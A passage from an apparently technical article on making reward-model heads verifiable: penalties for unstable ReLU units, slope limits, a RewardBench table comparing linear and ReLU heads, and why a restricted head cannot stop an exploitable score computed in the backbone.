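This penalty is zero exactly when the box has no unstable units, and the head is then affine on the box. The original toy head has no unstable units within 0.05 of the response (0.9, 0.7). When that distance increases to 0.06, unit 2 becomes unstable and adds 0.02 to the penalty. A strong penalty pushes the head towards being affine around every training response, but responses outside those boxes can still have many unstable units.

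Li and colleagues explain that the bounds computed by the verifier α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so a training program can adjust the network's weights to tighten them. The program can also alternate between searching for counterexamples and training on them. *Hyperlyve* helps by returning at least one counterexample for every region that fails.

**Limited slopes.** The length of a head's gradient is at most L = Σ |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖, whichever units are on. A preference with margin m therefore cannot reverse if each hidden state shifts by less than m/(2L), and verifying this requires no search. Training can keep L below a chosen limit so that this distance does not become too small. The bound on the gradient can be loose. When changes are measured coordinate by coordinate, the same sum gives 12 for the toy head, twice the true value of 6 on the unit square.

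A low limit on the slope also makes it harder to penalize small but serious errors. If a correct and an incorrect solution have hidden states 0.1 apart and the steepest allowed slope is 6, their scores can differ by at most 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct solution would then have at most a 65 percent chance of being preferred, however obvious the mistake.

### How much accuracy does a simpler head lose?

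GRM allows a direct comparison between linear and ReLU heads. Yang and colleagues trained both types of head on two backbones, with either 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs. They also trained each backbone to keep generating text, using either an SFT loss, which teaches it to write the preferred response, or a DPO loss, which teaches it to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

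| Backbone | Comparisons | Text loss | Linear head | ReLU head, 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | DPO | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | SFT | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | DPO | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | SFT | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | DPO | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | SFT | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | DPO | 77.8 | 78.6 |
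| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | SFT | 78.3 | 78.4 |

Both heads average about 73.4 over the eight rows. The linear head ties or leads with the larger dataset, and the ReLU head scores higher in three of the four rows with the smaller one. The heads seem to have different strengths. The ReLU head does better on the "Chat-Hard" questions in all eight rows, by 0.7 to 2.0 points, while the linear head does better on reasoning in six.

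The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the linear version used a text loss with a tenth of the weight. Some of the gaps also look like noise. With Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, the linear head trailed by 10 points on reasoning under one text loss and led by 15 under the other. Still, there is no sign in these results that a developer loses much overall by choosing the linear head, which needs no verifier.

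### Does the complexity just move into the backbone?

A restricted head doesn't prevent the backbone from computing a bad score. Suppose the backbone computes an exploitable score and stores it in the first coordinate of the hidden state. A head that returns that coordinate is linear, monotone and concave, with a slope of 1, yet the reward model is as easy to exploit as the stored score. RMSNorm would limit the size of that score but wouldn't make it correct.

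Most of the learning happens in the backbone in any case. Yang and colleagues compared a frozen Gemma backbone under a trainable nonlinear head with a fine-tuned backbone under a linear head. As the training data grew from 8,000 to 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.1 to 68.8 to 72.1 percent. The frozen model's accuracy barely changed, at 62.2, 63.9 and 63.8 percent, because its flexible head couldn't make up for hidden states that lacked the necessary information.

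The objection therefore applies to ReLU heads as well as simple ones. Replacing a ReLU head with a linear one moves little complexity into the backbone, because most of the complexity was already there. The linear head also can't add sharp spikes of its own, and its caps hold for any backbone that ends in the same normalization step. The embedding gap still affects proofs about smaller sets of hidden states.

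A developer can train the reward model normally, freeze the backbone and then fit the restricted head, so that the backbone can't adapt to the restriction. Judging by the *RewardUQ* results, this should reduce accuracy less than in the frozen Gemma test, which used a general-purpose backbone.
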